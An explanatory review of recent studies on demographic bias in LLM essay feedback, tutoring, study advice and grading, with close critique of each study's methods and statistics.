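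The last step starts by calculating the concentration of each list's words in the comments. For "Black" words, this is the percentage of all words in a set of comments that are on the list for Black students. A 100-word comment that includes "powerful", "perspective" and "our" might score 3%. A regression then estimates how much each description changes the concentration, holding constant the essay's score, the real student's characteristics, the assignment and the model.

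### How the comments changed

Students described as below standard got short comments that were mostly about errors, such as the spelling of "loooked", and used words like "should", "unclear" and "proofread". Typical words in the comments for students described as above standard were "potential", "nuanced" and "exploring".

The models gave English learners more feedback on spelling, verbs and apostrophes and less on evidence, claims and reasoning. For students with a learning disability, they combined praise with requests for shorter and simpler sentences, often phrased with "let's" and "we".

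Describing the student's race changed what the feedback was about as well as its tone. Comments for Black students more often praised personal experience and mentioned leadership or systemic problems. GPT-3.5 suggested that one writer consider how community service could empower "young Black leaders". Comments for Hispanic students more often concerned correct English, culture and family. In one case, GPT-4o gave "family responsibilities" as an example of the student's possible other commitments. Comments for Asian students more often mentioned respect, education and academic English. White students received more comments about evidence and argument structure, and the models more often discouraged them from writing in the first person. Black and White students who submitted the same essay might therefore revise it differently, for example by adding or removing a personal story.

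Sometimes only the reason for a correction changed. GPT-4o told an English learner to capitalise "I" because this is an important rule of English grammar. It told a Hispanic student that doing so would keep the writing formal and correct, and an Asian student to do so "to show self-respect and attention to detail".

The models' feedback to girls was more personal. Llama-3.1 8B's feedback included "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", and GPT-3.5's included a suggestion to discuss how volunteering benefits "girls like us". Boys more often got a plain request for further evidence or reasoning. Feedback to students described as unmotivated was also more enthusiastic, with words such as "great", "love" and "let's".

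The table shows the regression results. The baseline is the percentage of words from each list when the prompt did not describe the student, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Word list | Baseline | Change with that description | Change with the opposite or comparison description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | 10.61 | +2.37 | −4.25 (high achievement) |
| English learner | 4.91 | +3.83 | none tested |
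| Learning disability | 3.26 | +3.33 | none tested |
| Unmotivated | 5.80 | +4.26 | +0.96 (motivated) |
| Black | 1.04 | +1.87 | +0.35 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.71 | +2.01 | +0.31 (White) |
| Asian | 2.45 | +1.44 | +0.32 (White) |
| Female | 6.08 | +0.58 | −0.35 (male) |

In 100 words of feedback, a student described as Black would see about three words from the "Black" list instead of one, and an English learner would see nearly nine from the corresponding list instead of five. The change for girls is much smaller, from 6.1 words to 6.7, and few readers would notice it in a single comment.

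The last column shows that calling a student White also raised the share of "Black" words, by a third, so some of the effect comes from mentioning race at all. The difference between the Black and White descriptions is 1.52 points, rather than 1.87. Similarly, calling a student motivated produced more of the enthusiastic "unmotivated" words than saying nothing about motivation.

Describing a student as high-achieving changed the feedback more than describing one as low-achieving, accounting for 4.25 of the 6.62 points between the two descriptions. Feedback written without a description was therefore closer to what the models gave weak students than to what they gave strong ones. Tan told The Hechinger Report that even these baseline comments were rather discouraging and focused on corrections. A school that never enters descriptions would avoid the differences, but all its students would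 get the baseline comments.

The researchers also replaced the descriptions with names associated with a gender or race, and the effects were weaker and noisier. An ordinary feedback tool is much more likely to receive a name than the sentence "this student is Black", so the figures in the table probably overstate what happens when a teacher pastes in an essay with the name at the top. They are a better guide to tools that draw on school records.

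### How far the word counts can be trusted

The descriptions almost certainly changed the comments, because the essays were identical, the differences appeared in several models, and many of the effects are at least 20 times their standard errors. It is less clear how to interpret the changes.

The prompt included an instruction to address "the student's needs", so ignoring a student's learning disability might count as a failure to follow instructions. This is a reasonable defence of some change in the comments for English learners and students with disabilities. It doesn't justify changes based on race, because being Black is not a need and the prompt gave no reason to think that a Black student's essay required less attention to evidence. Repeating the test without the phrase would show how much of the effect depends on it.

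The sizes in the table may also be too large, because the researchers apparently chose the distinctive words and measured their concentration in the same feedback. Some words on the "Black" list will be there partly because they happened to be common in those particular comments, so counting them in the same comments overstates how distinctive they are. The usual remedy is to choose the words using half of the essays and count them in the other half.

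This problem affects some results more than others. Luck in choosing the "Black" words would raise their share for students described as Black and lower it for those described as White. But their share was above the baseline for students described as White, so luck cannot explain that rise. Luck could more easily account for the gender result, which is small and fits the pattern luck would produce, with girls above the baseline and boys below it. Still, with 2,400 sets of comments for each description, chance probably explains only part of the gender difference.

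At a z-score threshold of 1.96, about 150 words in a vocabulary of 3,000 reasonably common words would pass by chance, 75 in each direction. Requiring a word to pass in at least two of the four models would reduce this to about 11 in each direction. The z-scores are also too high because the formula treats each word as an independent event, although a model that corrects "i" to "I" once may do so five times in the same essay. The 20 words with the highest scores are the least likely to be false alarms. *Fightin' Words* warns that the method does not clearly separate words that matter from words that don't.

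Tan and colleagues report no correction for multiple comparisons. Adamczyk (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction in a similar test of school counselling, with 15 descriptions, six models and 243,000 responses. This correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences reported as significant. Adamczyk also varies how much other information the model receives about the student, from none to detailed measures of performance. Adding this to the essay test would be useful, because a description may matter less once the model has better information.

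The word lists also depended heavily on the assignment. For race and gender, only 24 to 38% of the distinctive words for one essay topic were also distinctive for the other. "Responsibility" and "peer", for example, come up naturally in a discussion of community service but rarely in one about Mars. The descriptions affected the comments on both topics, but LLMs don't use the same distinctive words for Black or female students on every assignment. An auditor who searched comments on lab reports for the 20 published words might find none and wrongly conclude that the tool was fair.

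Tan and colleagues also say that the descriptions often had effects ten times as large as those of the real characteristics of the student or essay. However, they built the word lists to detect the effects of descriptions, not differences in quality, so a measure designed to distinguish good essays from bad ones might give a different ratio.

### Did some students get less criticism?

The study's most serious claim is that Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated and learning-disabled students received more praise and less constructive criticism than the students they were compared with. Researchers have found the same combination of positive feedback bias and feedback withholding in human evaluators. A student told only that her story is powerful may feel encouraged but has little to work on.

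The word lists support this claim to different degrees. The support is fairly strong for Black students, whose comments contained "great" and "excellent" more often and "unclear", "evidence", "claim" and "specific" less often. For Hispanic students, the models seem to have criticized arguments less but language more. All three lists for minority students include "polished", which is usually a polite way of saying that the writing needs more work.

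In the published word lists, comments to students described as unmotivated contained more of "why", "how", "explain", "specific" and "convincing", which are words for discussing an argument. Comments to students described as motivated contained more of "grammatical", "correct", "formal" and "rephrasing". The lists are a poor fit with the account in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026), which reports that unmotivated students got more basic edits and motivated students got more help with arguments. If anything, the supposedly unmotivated students may have received more useful comments, in a more cheerful tone.

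Counting words cannot answer such questions, because "evidence" appears both in "great evidence" and in "this needs evidence". To measure withheld criticism directly, readers who did not know the student's description would have to label each comment as praise, correction or a substantive suggestion. Croft did something similar for human evaluators with her two highlighter pens.

The study also provides no evidence about learning, since no student read the comments or revised an essay. *An exploratory field study of students' memory for written feedback comments* (2024) gives one reason to think that the mix of comments matters. A few days after 279 students received feedback on a practice exam, they remembered on average only a quarter of the comments, and were more likely to remember criticism than praise. Students may therefore remember less of their feedback when praise replaces criticism,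 though they may not use the comments they remember.

### When adapting to a student is good teaching

In *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* (2026), Tan and colleagues write that adapting feedback to students is not undesirable in itself and may be better than ignoring who they are. Many educators agree, and favour teaching that draws on students' cultures and experiences. Tan and colleagues object to the way LLMs adapt. A teacher who knows a student might decide to begin with encouragement or to concentrate on grammar that week, whereas the models made similar adjustments for everyone with the same label.

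This distinction is a good one, though a tired teacher may also work from labels. It is clearest where the essay shows what the student needs. If an English learner's essay has verb errors, the model can detect them without knowing who wrote it. The label adds no information about those errors, but in the study, adding it changed the balance of comments even though the essays were no worse.

Teachers also vary their comments with a student's performance, but apparently not in the way the models did. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) counted the comments one teacher gave to strong and weak students in writing courses. Praise made up 42% of the comments for strong students and 27% for weak ones, but the share of comments about mistakes was nearly the same, at 13% for strong students and 14% for weak ones. One teacher can't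 serve as a standard, but the example shows that feedback to weak writers need not shift toward spelling.

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared university instructors with LLMs and found that the instructors' tone became warmer as the grade rose, while the LLMs' tone stayed positive and hardly changed. Together with the essay study, this suggests that LLMs adapt their feedback too much to how a student is described and not enough to the student's work, although the two studies used different tasks and measures. Mah and Tan also found that highly skilled teachers, unlike LLMs, commented on several levels of the writing and treated students as authors with choices to make.

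Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, a nonprofit, told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. But criticism may also drive students away if it seems to come from a hostile source. Research on what psychologists call wise feedback suggests that feedback can, to some extent, offer both encouragement and criticism.

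Wise feedback combines criticism with high standards and an assurance that the student can meet them. In *The mentor's dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) found that this combination worked equally well for Black and White students. They also tested general praise before the criticism in one experiment, and high standards without the assurance in the other. Neither worked as well as the full combination. In the essay study, the LLMs' additions for Black students were much closer to general praise than to wise feedback.

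Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, tested the idea in schools with randomised experiments. Seventh-graders received critical comments on an essay from their own teachers, with or without a message about high standards and confidence in the student. In one experiment the message made students more likely to hand in a revision, and in another it improved the final drafts. The effects were generally stronger for African American students than for White students, and strongest for African American students with little trust in their school. UT Austin's College of Liberal Arts also reports fewer disciplinary incidents the following year and higher college enrolment more than five years later. These outcomes are remarkable for a short message and need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

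*Wise feedback and trust in higher education*, a later study of 94 undergraduates, did not reproduce the earlier findings. The students trusted their instructors and the university from the start, and their trust stayed high whether or not they received the message. The results fit two explanations equally well: wise feedback may work by restoring trust, and so do little for students who already have plenty, or it may not work at all.

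A developer could easily add a sentence about high standards to every comment, for every student, without using any labels. Students might not believe it, though, because a program's assurance that it knows they can do better is not based on knowing them. *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, a randomised trial from 2026, gives some support for this doubt. Students revised an argumentative essay equally well after comments from an AI or a teacher, to within 0.35 standard deviations, but the AI's comments motivated them less. The researchers had matched the comments for length, format and focus, so the source may affect motivation even when it makes little difference to the revision.

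A simpler improvement is to replace labels with goals. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she avoids giving it background information about students. She might instead write that a student usually produces one to three sentences and that the aim is four or five. Such a prompt specifies what help to give, and a teacher can check whether it is true. Tan recommends that teachers review comments before students see them, which would catch a phrase like "girls like us". Review would be less effective at catching missing criticism, because a teacher who reads one friendly comment cannot know what feedback the same essay would have received under another description of the student.

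### Older models and newer tests

All four models are now several generations old. They were still a sensible choice because school products such as MagicSchool and SchoolAI commonly run on models like these, as Sparks points out. But the figures in the table can't be taken as estimates for current models. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the essay test on the newest models.

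The closest substitutes use different tasks. *Feedback or Filtering?*, presented at a conference in March 2026, submitted 652 short texts by adolescents to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V2, with and without information about the writer. When the models had this information, their explanations of their scores focused less on emotional insight and more on grammar, structure and clarity. The two people who coded each set of explanations did not know whether the prompts had included the information. Scores also rose, by about one standard deviation for Gemini (*d* = 1.01). The prompts gave race, gender identity, sexual orientation, religion and social class together, so the study cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The results do suggest that models beyond the four in the essay study are sensitive to descriptions of the writer.

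Zhao and colleagues included the newer GPT-5-mini in their test of mathematics and science tutoring. A statement about the student's first language produced an average difference of 0.21 in the quality of GPT-5-mini's physics tutoring, on a scale where they consider 0.10 the smallest important difference. Names consistently affected this model less than direct statements did, which agrees with the essay study.

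Llama-3.1 8B, the only model that both studies tested, behaved differently as a tutor. It hardly responded to direct statements about a student's background, with only one of 12 averages above 0.10. But names that suggested both gender and ethnicity produced a difference of 0.21 in one subject. A model that seems fair when told a student's background may therefore still respond to the student's name, and a result from essay feedback may not apply to tutoring, even for the same model.

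Tan and colleagues predict that larger or more advanced models alone will not solve the problem. The tutoring results are consistent with that, since the four more capable tutors all showed wider gaps than Llama-3.1 8B. But five models are too few to establish a trend, and a developer might well succeed in training a model to ignore irrelevant descriptions. Anyone with the 600 essays could check whether a current model still has the problem, preferably by choosing the word lists on one half of the essays and testing them on the other.

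## Essay feedback after gendered words and names were swapped

To audit essay feedback, Du and colleagues measured how much the meaning of a whole comment changed when they changed the gender of the student or of the people the student wrote about. They did not use word lists, which depend heavily on the assignment.

The researchers had six LLMs comment on 600 argumentative essays from a public collection of about 24,000. The models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3-8B. The researchers chose essays that already contained gendered words, which made up 0.84% of the text, or about three words in a 350-word essay.

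### Changing the essay or changing the author

One experiment changed the essays but not the prompt. The researchers used a list of 192 word pairs, such as "he" and "she", to replace male words with female ones in 300 essays and do the reverse in the other 300. For example, a passage about a boy who wants to be a Seagoing Cowboy became one about a girl who wants to be a Seagoing Cowgirl. The researchers checked the replacements by hand for sense and grammar.

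In the published examples, these words describe people in the essay, not its author. A boy may write about his mother, and a student of any gender may write about a woman who is late for work. Du and colleagues reason that students often choose examples that match their own gender. This is plausible, but it makes the words only a weak cue to the student's gender.

The other experiment left all 600 essays unchanged and described the student in the prompt as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school, with matching pronouns.

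### Turning comments into distances

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a comment's meaning. Comments with similar meanings get similar lists. Du and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model that produces a list of 3,072 numbers for each comment. Each list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine distance measures how much two arrows differ in direction.

If the lists had only two numbers, the comment for John might be (3, 4) and the comment for Emily (4, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each arrow has a length of √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing 24 by 5 × 5 gives 0.96, the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so the cosine distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles.

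The researchers used a permutation test to judge whether an average distance was larger than chance would produce. If gender makes no difference, it should not matter which comments are labelled "original" and which "swapped". A computer therefore pools the 300 comments of each kind, splits them at random into two new groups of 300 and calculates the average distance between the groups. It does this 5,000 times. The p-value is the share of reshuffles whose average distance is at least as far from the mean of all the reshuffles as the real result is, so if 50 of the 5,000 are, p is 0.01. The test does not assume a bell-shaped distribution, which is useful because the true distribution of distances between comments is unknown.

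### The results

Replacing male words with female ones significantly changed the comments from all six models, while the reverse swap did so in none. The description of the author affected the comments in only three models. The table shows the effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) for cosine distance.

| Model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | Author described as John or as Emily |
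|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.257 | 0.005 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.004 | 0.618 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.269 | 0.017 | 1.192 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.294 | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.281 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.288 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two embeddings. The effects of the author's description were 0.195 for GPT-5 mini, 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 1.116 for Llama-3-8B, and the effects of changing male words to female ones were between 0.30 and 0.35. This second measure adds almost no independent evidence, although Du and colleagues take its agreement with the first as a sign that the findings are robust. OpenAI's embeddings all have a length of 1, and for embeddings of that length the squared straight-line distance is always twice the cosine distance.

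The names John and Emily had an effect on Llama-3-8B's feedback that is large by the usual convention. In a test of tutoring, Zhao and colleagues found that direct statements about a student hardly affected the closely related Llama-3.1 8B, so the effect of the names may depend on the task or on the details of the prompt.

A large *d* also means something different here than it does for test scores, because the distance between comments doesn't measure their quality. A comment and its Spanish translation are some distance apart even though they give the same advice. Emily's comments may have been worse than John's, better, or equally useful in a different tone.

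In the repeat runs, where each model got 300 unchanged essays a second time, the average distance differed from the reshuffled average by no more than 0.0003. For the change from male to female words, the difference was between 0.0075 and 0.0107, at least 25 times as large in every model. Random variation between runs therefore does not explain the effect. (Three of the six repeat runs still had p-values below 0.05, so with this test a significant result can be a minute one.)

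### What the reshuffling controls for

The results of the repeat runs seem inconsistent with the published formula. Under that formula, the real average uses only pairs of comments on the same essay, while the reshuffled average uses almost only pairs on different essays. Two comments on the same essay about driverless cars should be much closer in meaning than a comment on driverless cars and a comment on the exploration of Venus, so the real average should be far lower, whether or not gender matters. But for GPT-5 mini's repeat run, the two averages were 0.1610 and 0.1612.

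The most likely explanation is that the calculation compared every comment in one group with every comment in the other. Only one in 300 pairs would then be about the same essay, too few to affect the average much. If so, the test measures whether the two groups of comments differ overall, which is reasonable but less sensitive than comparing comments on the same essay. The zeros in the table would then be only weak evidence that a model ignored gender.

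Reshuffling also cannot separate a change in advice from a change in vocabulary. If an essay is about a girl who wants to be a cowgirl, a sensible comment will contain "she" and "cowgirl". An LLM that gave the same advice on both versions, with only those words changed, would still produce two groups of comments that differ. The quoted words count towards the measured effect because the real grouping keeps "he" and "she" apart, while reshuffling spreads them evenly over both groups. Du and colleagues argue instead that the test allows for quoted words, because the reshuffled groups draw on all the essays. An auditor could estimate how much of the effect comes from quoted words by swapping the gendered words in the comments on the original essays, using the same 192 pairs, and measuring how much that alone changes the comments.

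The asymmetry is the audit's most striking result. Du and colleagues relate it to earlier findings that LLMs treat the masculine as the default, but their method makes that reading doubtful. For any one essay, the distance between John's comment and Emily's is the same whichever version came first. If the researchers had started with the 300 female versions and changed them to male ones, they would have measured the same distances and reported the opposite asymmetry.

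The difference must therefore come from the two sets of essays. Perhaps one set had more gendered words, or words that matter more to the subject. Changing "she" to "he" for the author of an article about Venus barely changes a comment on the essay's use of evidence, but changing the Seagoing Cowboys to Seagoing Cowgirls alters the topic and introduces an error, since the real ones were men who looked after livestock on ships to Europe after the Second World War. Comparing two sets matched for topic and number of gendered words would show whether any asymmetry remains.

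A sharper test needs only two comments on each original essay, a first and a repeat, and one on the swapped version. If gender makes no difference, the swapped version's comment should differ from the first comment no more than the repeat does. The computer can then randomly exchange the labels "swapped" and "repeat" within each essay, which keeps the topic constant.

The experiment with stated authors cannot separate the effect of gender from that of school type, because John, Emily and Alex also attend different types of school. A model might associate single-sex schools with wealth, religion or selective admission. The names also affect the comparison of feedback, since a comment that begins "Well done, Emily" has a different embedding from one that begins "Well done, John".

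The comments for Alex support this doubt. If only gender mattered, the comments for a gender-neutral student might fall between those for the other two. In GPT-4o mini, the comments for Emily differed from those for Alex about as much as from those for John (0.0163 and 0.0164 above the reshuffled averages), and the comments for John and Alex differed nearly as much (0.0131). Three names and three types of school could easily produce this pattern. Giving all three students the same school, and deleting names and pronouns from the comments before computing the distances, would remove both problems.

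### Suggestions and instructions

Two researchers independently read examples from the parts of the data where the groups' comments differed most. They saw a difference in how much choice the comments left the writer. GPT-4o mini's comments for John included phrases such as "You could have used" and "If you're interested in this", while those for Emily included "Avoid overly complex sentences" and "Focus on the errors I mentioned".

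Psychologists call the first kind of language autonomy-supportive and the second controlling. Du and colleagues combined the two in a supportiveness score:

S = (supportive expressions − controlling expressions) / total words

A 200-word comment with five expressions like "you could explore" and one like "you must" would score (5 − 1) / 200 = 0.02.

The difference is much smaller in the counts than in the quotations. Du and colleagues give the rate of autonomy-supportive expressions in GPT-4o mini's comments as 28 per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. No natural comment contains 28 such expressions in 100 words, so the unit is probably something else, but the rates can still be compared. John's is about 3% higher than Emily's. Alex's, for the neutral description, is the lowest, so calling the student Emily slightly increased this kind of language. John's comments also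 contained fewer controlling expressions than Emily's or Alex's. All these counts come from samples of 50 comments drawn from the groups that had separated clearly, which would tend to exaggerate any difference.

A student who cannot tell which of her sentences are too complex may get more from an instruction to shorten them than from a suggestion that she consider her style. But if girls regularly got instructions where boys got choices, girls might get less practice in making their own decisions as writers. The audit can't show whether that happens, because no student read these comments.

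The evidence for a difference in tone is better. GPT-4o mini used "I" and similar words twice as often for Emily as for John, though the rates were only 0.16 and 0.08 per 100 words. That is about once in every two 300-word comments for Emily and once in every four for John. Tan and colleagues, who used different essays and a different method, also found that comments for girls were more personal and enthusiastic.

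Llama-3-8B used "you" and "your" 15.78 times per 100 words when the essay's original male words had been swapped for female ones, and 8.54 times when they had not. The published excerpts suggest that this is because the model was writing for a different reader. One comment on an original essay discusses what "the student" understands, as if written for a teacher, while the comment on a swapped essay addresses the student directly. Some of the extra warmth in feedback on essays with female words may come from this change of reader. An auditor could prevent the change by stating in the prompt who will read the comment.

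### Names, wording and code

Outside essay feedback, several recent tests found little or no effect of gender. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) specified a man's or a woman's name as the sign-off in requests for workplace letters and emails. The name made no significant difference to the length, complexity or vocabulary of the resulting text.

The style of the request did affect the responses. GPT-4 rewrote 427 real requests in two styles, one with more hedges, more "we", more questions like "isn't it?" and more adjectives like "lovely", which earlier research associates with women. Four LLMs generally responded to this style with simpler text, and GPT-4's responses were also less formal. A student who types "maybe we could look at my essay together?" might therefore get a plainer reply than one who types "review my essay", whatever their genders, and an audit that only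 swapped names would miss this difference. But part of the effect may be superficial. In the published example, the friendlier request produced a friendly introduction before the draft email, which would lower the reading level of the whole reply even if the two emails were equally good.

*Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gender difference in whether people's LLM-assisted code worked. But when LLMs reviewed the code, they approved 70.6% of the women's submissions and 62.9% of the men's. If this is bias, it favours women, who are stereotyped as weaker at programming. The evidence for bias is thin, because the men and women had submitted different code, and because the statistical test treated 1,067 reviews as independent although they covered only 97 submissions, each reviewed 11 times. In a separate experiment that varied only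 the prompt, code written for "Jack" and for "Sarah" passed the tests about equally often.

### Advice on careers and degrees

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM's bias passes into what students write. They measured the share of sentences in a career plan that describe the person as independent, ambitious or successful. When they told Llama-3.3 70B to write the plans based only on the person's experience and skills, the share was 61.0% for men and 59.1% for women with the same biography, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.105). Telling the model to follow gender stereotypes lowered the women's share to 28.8% and hardly changed the men's.

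The researchers then asked 123 undergraduates to write such plans. The table shows how much higher the share was in plans for men.

| Help the students had | Gap between plans for men and for women |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| LLM told to go by experience and skills | 3.2 points |
| LLM told to follow gender stereotypes | 24.2 points |

Students who had the neutral LLM stereotyped less than students who had no AI, but there were only about 20 plans for each gender in each condition, so the difference between 11.7 and 3.2 points could easily be chance. The stereotyping LLM had a clear effect, but a school would have to choose or write a stereotyping prompt to get it. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of German students who wrote peer reviews with an LLM's suggestions. It found no significant gender bias in the suggestions or the reviews.

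The results are less reassuring when LLMs advise students on what to study. In Italian, a student can hardly ask for such advice without revealing their gender, because "undecided" is *indeciso* for a man and *indecisa* for a woman. In *Beyond Names*, Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues (2026) asked 11 commercial LLMs to recommend five degrees and changed only these gendered word endings. In one pair of answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended computer engineering and economics to both students. It also recommended medicine, communication and biotechnology to the man, and nursing, language mediation and psychology to the woman.

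They scored each list from 0 to 15 by how many science and technology degrees it contained and how high they ranked. They then calculated how far, on average, one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. This was 1.20 points when the prompts used only masculine or feminine endings, and 1.73 when they also contained names.

Most of that gap comes from an unusual kind of prompt, which begins "You are a student" and so asks the LLM to play the student. The gap was 2.62 points with that prompt, 0.50 when the prompt began "I am a student", as a real student would write, and 0.57 when a parent asked about a son or daughter. Half a point on a 15-point scale is a better estimate of the gap a student would face in practice, at least if she doesn't mention her interests.

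*Where Should I Study?* (2025) collected over 25,000 recommendations from LLMs for 360 simulated profiles that varied in gender, nationality and economic status. The models steered men towards engineering, and women and transgender people towards social policy. Even when the prompt emphasised a strong background in engineering, the models often suggested social policy to women and transgender users.

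Human advice may be no better than an LLM's. Lekfuangfu and Lordan (2026), in *Stephen versus Stephanie?*, asked British pupils aged 15 and 16 to advise a fictitious pupil of their own age, and the degrees and careers they recommended also depended on whether that pupil was a boy or a girl. Benedetto and colleagues did not compare the LLMs with human advisers. That comparison would be the most useful next test for a school deciding whether to let students ask a chatbot about university.

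## Grading when only the writing style differs

A school could remove names and labels from essays before an LLM grades them, much as many universities mark exams anonymously. The LLM might still infer a student's background from the prose and apply a stereotype, or it might mark down slang, dialect or non-native phrasing regardless of who wrote it, much like a speech recogniser can count an accent as a reading error.

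### Guessing the writer from the essay

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested how much GPT-4o can infer about students from their essays. They used 5,592 essays on six topics from PERSUADE, the same collection Tan and colleagues used. In separate sessions, the model predicted each student's gender, predicted whether English was the student's first language, and scored the essay from 1 to 6. For the two predictions, it could also answer "uncertain."

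GPT-4o guessed the gender of only 8% of the writers, and 92% of those guesses were right. It guessed the first language of 99% and was right about 82% of the time. A rule of always answering "native" would have been right more often, because 90% of the students were native speakers. That rule would never have found a non-native writer, though, so GPT-4o's guesses may still contain some information. GPT-4o beat the rule on only one topic, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native speakers. It was right for 86% of the essays on that topic, compared with 75% for the rule.

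An older study, Kwako and Ormerod's *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (2024), found the same exception. They trained XLNet, a 2019 language model, to score PERSUADE essays, then froze its internal features and trained a new final step to predict students' backgrounds from them. Predictions of who was an English learner agreed well with the records for essays about distance learning (kappa 0.75), but kappa never exceeded 0.33 on other topics. Predictions of gender and race were weak on all topics.

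LLMs can sometimes infer a student's language background from an essay, but it is much less clear that they use it when they grade. When GPT-4o guessed the first language correctly, its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native ones. When it guessed wrongly or answered "uncertain", the difference was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. This pattern is consistent with unfair treatment of writers recognised as non-native but does not establish it, because Yang and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4o's scores were too high or too low. The writers it recognised probably also had the most distinctive English, which may make their essays harder for any grader to score. Two thirds of the non-native writers in the sample wrote about distance learning, so the overall result mostly reflects that topic.

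Kwako and Ormerod also could not tell whether XLNet's scores depended on what its features revealed about the writer. The gaps were small. Among students with the same human score, XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys, and Black students 0.07 lower than White students.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) reports a larger gap. Gayed used a version of Google's Gemma 3, trained on 480 scored essays, to mark 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Human raters had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. In the high band, it agreed with the human raters on 86% of German speakers' essays but only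 52% of Japanese speakers' essays.

Gayed leaves open whether this is bias. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5, and if the German speakers' essays were mostly near 5, they deserved higher scores than essays near 4. This seems likely to explain at least part of the gap, since 61% of the German speakers' essays reached the high band compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers', and a group that much stronger overall will usually be stronger within each band too. The raters' exact scores would settle the question, but the public collection contains only the bands.

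### The same answer in different styles

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing the answers themselves. They answered 60 questions correctly in standard English, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three versions, one with spelling and grammar errors, one in informal language and one in non-native phrasing. One informal solution begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", and the non-native version contains the phrase "2x is becoming 8".

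Two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to ignore grammar, spelling, punctuation and writing style, and not to penalise informal language or non-standard English. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average compared with the original versions.

| Rewritten essays | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
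| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Spelling and grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the average change was only about a tenth of a point. The largest losses were both in mathematics: 0.40 points for non-native phrasing with Qwen and 0.35 points for informal phrasing with Llama. The Llama result could easily be due to chance.

Jadhav and colleagues report a Cohen's *d* of 4.25 for Llama's penalty on informal essays. They divide the average loss by the spread of the losses, not the spread of the scores, so this *d*, though extremely high by the usual convention, mainly measures how consistent the penalty was. Since the models gave whole-number scores, the published figures imply that at least 16 of the 20 informal essays lost exactly two points.

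Twenty essays are enough to establish an effect that consistent. The smaller results are less certain because the study made 18 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0028, and neither Qwen's penalty for errors in essays (p = 0.010) nor its penalty for non-native phrasing in mathematics (p = 0.017) would remain significant.

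The more serious doubt is whether the rewritten essays were still equally good. Turning a formal argument into slang can blur a distinction or drop a qualification, and Jadhav and colleagues had no independent readers check that the arguments survived. Few students would write a whole essay in the style of "u gotta" anyway. The prompt excluded style from the grading, so if the arguments did survive, the models failed to follow a clear instruction. Without that instruction, a lower mark for an essay full of slang would often be fair, because most writing teachers grade style.

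Jadhav and colleagues conclude that prompt instructions cannot reliably remove this bias. Their results support that, but they don't show how much, if at all, the instructions reduced the penalty, because the researchers never ran the test without them.

### Dialect in mathematics answers

*Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, 2025) tested how dialect affects the scores given to real students' work. The researchers took 394 answers from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, each with one of four grammatical features of African American English, such as "done" in "He done more than Andre" or "be" in "They be similar". They changed that one feature to standard English, and GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4.

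The original answers averaged 1.36 and the standardised ones 1.39, which is not a significant difference. The researchers also tried a prompt that described the four features and told the model not to grade students on them. With this prompt, scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the standardised ones.

The anti-bias instructions may not have caused the rise, because the dialect prompt also contained an easier rubric. The plain prompt required "complete explanation or justification" for a 4, whereas the dialect prompt required only complete and correct work. Many of the published answers are a single sentence with little explanation, so this change alone could have raised their scores. It would also explain why the standardised answers gained nearly as much as the originals.

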